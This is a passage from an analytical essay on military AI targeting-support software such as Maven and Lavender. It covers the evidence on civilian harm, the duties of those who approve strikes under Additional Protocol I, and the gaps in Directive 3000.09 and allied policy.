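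Airwars' broader criteria can include other forces' strikes, because several forces bomb Somalia and it is often hard to tell whose aircraft was responsible. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 had American support. A data appendix to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) lists 329 likely American strikes drawn from Airwars, but Africa Command had claimed only 245 of them. An article on Hiiraan Online warns that researchers who use these data without caveats may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States. If the share of wrongly attributed strikes changed around 2017, part of any recorded rise or fall in harm would come from misattribution.

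#### What would separate the software from the rules

From April to November 2017, the looser rules were in force but Maven had not yet arrived, so those months can help separate the effects of the two. If the harm per strike was already higher then, the rules are more likely to be the cause. If it rose only from December, Maven becomes a more plausible cause. But 37 incidents over almost 19 years is only about two a year, so a single unusually harmful strike could change the result.

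How much the crews used Maven is also somewhat uncertain, because special operators in Somalia at first disconnected it. Strikes carried out while it was disconnected came after Maven arrived, but its algorithms cannot have influenced them.

Shabibi's finding that harm rose does not show that Maven caused the rise, because the rule change explains it at least as well. His finding that nobody has produced evidence of a benefit is stronger, because those who claim the software protects civilians should supply that evidence. The military could do so by disclosing which strikes used Maven and comparing the civilian harm they caused with the harm from similar strikes without it.

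### The strike at Barisha

One strike is linked much more directly to a detection by software. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was trained on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

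Helicopters hit the vehicle and killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. A third man, Barakat, lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand. He told NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving him home. The American military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened another review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

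Manson's book revealed Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, so for more than six years anyone investigating the deaths did not know about one step in the decision. Her account doesn't conflict with the survivor's, because the two concern different things. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection alone could not show whether the men inside were fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid or labourers with coffee and pumpkin seeds.

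On this account, the detection gave the commander an option he would not otherwise have had. If the vehicle had carried fighters, the detection might have saved American lives, and a commander in the middle of a raid can't wait an hour to find out who is inside. It isn't clear whether he watched the video himself, what others told him about the vehicle, or whether anyone suggested firing a warning shot or following it for another minute. Those facts, rather than the detector's accuracy, would show how much choice he had.

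### Deaths and choices

Operators may have had considerable choice even when many civilians died. An officer exercises a great deal of discretion by reading a complete file, understanding that a strike on a junior militant will probably kill 20 civilians, and approving it under a rule that allows it. Clicking through 50 correct proposals without reading them involves almost no discretion, though it may harm no civilians.

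If the unnamed officers are right, most of the choices in Gaza were made by the people who set the score needed to put a name on the list and the permitted number of bystander deaths. A reviewer could change little in 20 seconds. The officer with the exam list had more influence over the outcome because he could open the source file and understood what it showed.

At Minab, the approving officer lacked evidence for a refusal. Nobody has shown that the officer lacked the authority to refuse, or that refusing would have had any adverse consequences. But if the on-screen record listed the building as an IRGC facility and showed no sign of a dispute, the officer had no particular reason to refuse. The analyst's 2019 note would have provided one. The Pentagon's report could show which image of the site the last reviewer opened and whether anyone asked for a newer one.

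## What the law and military policy require of the person who approves

An officer who approves a strike on the wrong building has not necessarily broken the law. Legality depends on the information available at the time and whether the officer and the staff did enough to check it. These duties are older than targeting software and apply whether a proposal came from an algorithm or a paper file. Military policy adds further rules, but most of those on AI were written for autonomous weapons, not for software that proposes targets to a person.

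### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties. The basic one, distinction, is that forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may attack only the combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the staff are unsure whether a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, still does, they must presume that it does.

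Article 57 of the protocol sets out what this means in practice for everyone who plans or decides on an attack:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
- They must take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm.
- They must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This is the rule of proportionality.
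- If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.
- They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Ukraine and nearly every NATO member. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, so it does not bind them. Customary law still does. It consists of rules that states follow as a legal obligation, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. States disagree more about details such as the presumption in cases of doubt, although the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a version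 of it since July 2023.

### One proposal on a screen

For the suspected command post on the edge of town, each duty calls for different information, and the software could hide any of it.

| Duty | What the approver needs to know | How the screen could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Who uses the building now, and for what | The label comes from an old record |
| Verification | How old the evidence is, where it came from, what contradicts it and what else the staff could check | One score replaces the separate reports |
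| Precautions | Which other weapons, times or targets would endanger fewer civilians | The ranking has no column for civilian harm |
| Proportionality | How many civilians are likely to be there, and what the strike would achieve | A zero means that nobody looked |
| Cancelling | Whether anything has changed since approval | New evidence goes into a file that nobody reopens |

The approver does not have to gather all this alone. Commanders have long relied on specialists, and Article 57 also covers the people who plan an attack. But a commander who relies on an analyst usually knows something about her training and can ask how sure she is. To rely on software in the same way, the commander needs to know how often it is wrong in similar conditions and what it does not check.

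Relying on the software's label is easy to defend when it labels an object in open desert as a tank, the image is an hour old, the officer has looked at it, and tests in that desert found few errors. It is much harder to defend when the software labels a building in a town as a target, the newest evidence of the building's use is two years old, and a drone is available to look again. The officer may honestly believe the label in both cases, but in the town he could easily have checked it.

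An officer who sees a warning sign, such as one analyst's view that the building is a council office, can no longer reasonably rely on the label alone, even if the software is usually right. If the software left the analyst's report out of its summary, the officer may have acted reasonably while the staff as a whole did not, because one of its members had the information and the system did not pass it on to the officer.

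### How much checking is feasible

Wolf explains that states usually take "feasible" to mean practicable, not merely possible, considering both humanitarian and military needs. On his reading, a force must take a precaution when the civilian harm it would prevent outweighs the military disadvantage, such as a delay, the need for extra staff or a greater chance that the target escapes.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 buildings on its list and 5% of the labels are wrong. If a new photograph would expose half of these errors, photographing every building would prevent 25 mistaken strikes. It would also delay the strikes by a day and occupy some drones. If the buildings will still be there tomorrow, the precaution looks feasible unless the drones have more urgent work. If the targets were 1,000 mobile launchers, the same delay might let most of them escape.

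Wolf shows that the duty to verify begins long before a person approves anything. Somebody first decides which kinds of people or objects the force may lawfully attack. The staff then chooses a method for recognising them and the features to look for. After that, the software classifies possible targets, a person confirms the classification, and another system may have to find the target. A mistake at any stage can kill civilians, so Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage. In his example, lawyers carefully and correctly judge a factory to be a military objective, but their care achieves little if the pilots are ordered to attack from so high that they can't tell it from similar civilian factories.

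The choice of features raises the hardest legal questions. A person carrying ammunition for an armed group may be a lawful target because of that activity, so software that detected it would be detecting the legally relevant conduct itself. Most software has to use proxies instead. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army. According to press reports, Israel's Lavender used much weaker ones, such as frequent changes of phone or address. Many civilians do the same in wartime, so an engineer has to combine many weak proxies and decide how strong a match is enough.

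In one of Wolf's examples, a person who matches every feature is a militant with 99% probability, but only half of the militants match every feature. If there are 1,000 militants, requiring a full match would put 500 of them on the list, along with about five civilians. If the staff instead accepts a partial match that finds 800 militants and is right about 90% of the names, the list would also include about 89 civilians. Wolf treats the choice between these settings as a precaution that a commander has to weigh and justify, so an administrator who changes the threshold is making a legal decision, even if no one has told him that.

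In this analysis, the reviewer's legal purpose is to catch civilians the software has wrongly listed. Wolf says a reviewer can do this by looking at some of the same data and asking whether the proposal seems right, which he calls a human plausibility test, or by checking something the software did not use. For the command post, this second method could mean watching who arrives in the morning. The added check has to distinguish targets from civilians, so confirming that a person on Lavender's list was male did little to catch errors.

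Wolf also argues that staff should first measure how many of the software's proposals are wrong, because otherwise nobody can judge what a further precaution would achieve. A precaution that halves the errors would do a great deal of good if 20 proposals in 100 are wrong. It would do less if only one in 100 is wrong, and might then no longer justify a long delay.

This is sensible, but the size of the list matters as much as the error rate. Among 37,000 people, the number that Israeli officers reported for Lavender, an error rate of 1% would put 370 civilians on the list, and halving that rate would remove 185 of them. Neither Wolf nor the law provides a formula for converting hours of delay into lives. Two honest commanders could therefore reach different answers, which gives a force that values speed considerable room to call a precaution unfeasible.

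### Proportionality and the reasonable commander

A building that is a lawful target can still be unlawful to attack at a particular moment because too many civilians are nearby. The test, called the reasonable military commander standard, is what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith in the same situation, with the information known at the time.

Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Four expected civilian deaths might be lawful in a strike on a headquarters directing an attack on a city and plainly excessive in a strike on an office where one clerk files supply forms, even though the screen would show the same number for both.

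Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software may encourage commanders to treat this judgement as arithmetic. She thinks the trend began before AI, since several armed forces already used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. With a cut-off of five, the local commander could approve the strike on the clerk's office, while a strike on the headquarters with six expected civilian deaths would go to a general. The cut-off determines who approves a strike, not whether it is lawful, but a commander with 40 cases to review may start to treat any strike below the cut-off as lawful.

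Dorsey is also concerned about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose the software estimates four deaths, and a new photograph then shows children's bicycles outside the building. An officer who hadn't seen the software's estimate might predict 12 deaths, while one who had might raise it only to six. She adds that commanders who routinely follow recommendations may gradually lose the skill of making the judgement themselves.

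These risks are plausible, though her policy note does not measure how often they occur among commanders. She overstates the problem when she writes that deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Software can display a range, and "2 to 15 expected deaths, upper floor not checked" would give a commander more information than a single figure of 4. Removing the estimate would not obviously help civilians, since a commander without one might assume that the building is empty.

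A commander's judgement also depends on the work done before the case arrives. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) use Israel's reported practice since October 2023 to argue that decision-support software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. They therefore challenge the assumption that such software is harmless because it only assists people. The facts of the Israeli case are disputed, but the order of work in the targeting cycle supports the general point. The commander decides in the fourth of six phases. If nobody had time to verify the target in the second, even a conscientious commander will be weighing civilian lives against a military advantage that may not exist.

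### Directive 3000.09 and decision-support software

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

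This standard is looser than it sounds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. In another note, the Service (2026) explains that a person can exercise the required judgement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon, which may then operate autonomously. So the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Officials who promise that a human will always make the final decision in MSS are describing a practice that goes beyond the directive, and they could change that practice without breaching it.

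It is also doubtful that the directive covers MSS. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a platform that displays a map, a target board and a ranking has no weapon of its own. However, the Department of Defense's category of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention or prioritise them, which is much of what MSS does. If a force connects the platform directly to a weapon's firing circuit, it becomes harder to claim that the software is separate from the weapon.

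If the directive covered the software, the interface would have to be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant personnel would have to be able to audit and explain the data sources. The military would also have to test the system realistically and certify the operators' training. But the software would not need the senior review that new autonomous weapons need before development and again before use, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. The directive does not require the screen to show contrary evidence or offer the option of waiting.

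The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. That concept fits a missile that locks on to the wrong ship, but it fits less well when a missile hits the building the staff selected and the staff were wrong about that building.

Members of Congress seem to agree that there is a gap. A provision in the House version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon revise the directive or its guidelines to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and the choice of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a big change. He said that in conventional planning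 many people with different expertise check one another, but that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached a decision. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, also wants oversight but fears that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improves.

A Senate panel had approved its own rules by July, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The two chambers still had no final bill in October (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*), so the House provision was only a proposal at that point.

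### What the 2026 AI strategy changed

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It weakened some of the less binding rules around the law of war and the 2023 directive, but left the law unchanged and the directive in place.

The strategy's section on responsible AI includes the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to Defense One (2026). The strategy also requires AI contracts to permit any lawful use, the wording at the centre of the dispute with Anthropic. Under such a contract, the law is the only outer limit on how the military may use a model, and the vendor can no longer set a stricter one.

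The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. The board could not waive a rule that Congress wrote into law, so it matters whether the House provision survives. In June, President Trump also directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

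The Pentagon has a policy on responsible AI that covers more than weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 on how ten AI projects were applying them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. But officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

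Ten projects out of more than 300 can't represent the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. In 2023 the division that helps to teach the tenets had permission to hire ten people, and by February 2026 it had filled three of those posts. The official who led the review pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not a binding instruction.

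One newer rule does concern what an operator reads. In October 2026 the Pentagon told its contracting staff to write the administration's "unbiased AI" principles into contracts for language models. One principle is that a model should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, so a targeting summary might have to state that no source has seen who works in the building. Contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about outputs that may violate the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. In those roughly three weeks, American forces would strike some 7,000 targets at the average pace of the Iran campaign, so a headquarters would need its own way to withdraw a faulty tool the same day.

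### Allied policy and international texts

Officers from different countries may work on the same target under different policies. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners use three policy wordings, all based on the same law.

Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Its principle of understanding covers defence AI in general and requires designers to build in ways for the relevant people to understand a system's output. NATO's 2021 principles similarly call for AI applications to be explainable and traceable. These commitments apply more directly to decision-support software than Directive 3000.09 does, but they are general, and a designer could claim to meet them with a one-line explanation that an officer has no time to check.

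In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. The declaration expressly includes decision-support systems. Under it, states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The United States' own main directive, by contrast, largely leaves out decision-support software.

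The long-running UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern only lethal autonomous weapons. The working definition of November 2024, which Dorsey quotes, covers a system that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention. A platform on which an officer approves each strike falls outside that definition, however little the officer can see. In resolution 79/239 of December 2024, on AI in the military domain, the General Assembly asked for states' views, particularly on matters other than autonomous weapons, but set no rules for targeting screens.

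| Text | Does it bind anyone? | Does it cover decision-support software? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Yes, states that joined; others mostly through custom | Yes, because it covers every attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, the Pentagon and its forces | Doubtful unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| House provision on the directive | Not law in October 2026 | Yes |
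| British and NATO principles | As policy, not as law | Yes, in general terms |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| UN working definition of November 2024 | No | No |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | No | Yes, in general terms |

The binding rules therefore apply to software like MSS but don't address it specifically. Even the vocabulary for weapons is unsettled. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions.

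### Who is responsible for the options

Palantir says that responsibility lies with the military user, which is largely right as a description of the law. A state is legally responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they bought. Article 57 places duties on those who plan or decide on an attack, and an engineer who wrote a ranking function a year earlier ordinarily did neither. American courts also give military contractors considerable protection against lawsuits over designs that the government approved.

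"The user" is more than one person. The officer who sets a threshold or a weight for an operation is arguably planning attacks, so the duty to verify applies to that officer too. A company engineer who adjusts the threshold at headquarters during the fighting is harder to classify. Critics such as Bode go further and argue that whoever designs the options shares in the decision. Their argument is persuasive as an account of how people choose, but it is not yet a rule a court could use to apportion blame.

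The approver may still be blamed for something he could not see. Criminal liability for a mistaken strike generally requires intent or something close to it, so an officer who honestly trusted a wrong record is unlikely to be convicted of a war crime, though the military may discipline him. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had known the building was a hospital.

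Palantir's position is that users are responsible for checking the data, but they can only be responsible if the screen makes clear what the software has not checked. A line such as "not compared with other agencies' databases" would have helped the Central Command staff who reportedly expected MSS to flag stale intelligence. Users would also need to be able to open every original report and see the settings in use.

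The critics would add a record of who chose each setting, so that an inquiry could investigate the people who shaped the options as well as the approver.

The ICRC asks for limits as well as information. It accepts that software can inform legally required decisions but not that it should replace human judgement in them. On a target board, this would mean presenting "this is a tank" separately from "strike it with artillery", so that an officer could accept one and refuse the other, and giving the officer time and a simple way to refuse. Some limits would have to apply before a case reaches the screen, because an approver can't correct overly permissive targeting rules by being careful with one case. Dorsey quotes the ICRC's warning that algorithms trained on such rules would bring death and destruction to civilians faster and on a larger scale.

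Advocates reply that the duty to verify can also require more technology. Wolf quotes the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the UN war crimes tribunal, which wrote that commanders must have their forces use "available technical means" to identify targets properly. He sees no inherent reason why software should produce more false targets than people. If tests showed that a detector spotted civilians whom analysts missed, leaving it switched off could breach the duty. On this argument, the screen would have to show schools, clinics and families as prominently as launchers, and armed forces would have to measure whether the software reduces mistakes.

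Most of these demands are compatible, and the main conflict is over how much time a review should take. If a rule required an officer to spend at least two minutes with the original evidence before approving each of 1,000 planned targets, the minimum would come to about 33 hours of work, or an hour and 40 minutes for a team of 20. It is hard to see how a commander could call that unfeasible when the targets are buildings that will still be there the next day.
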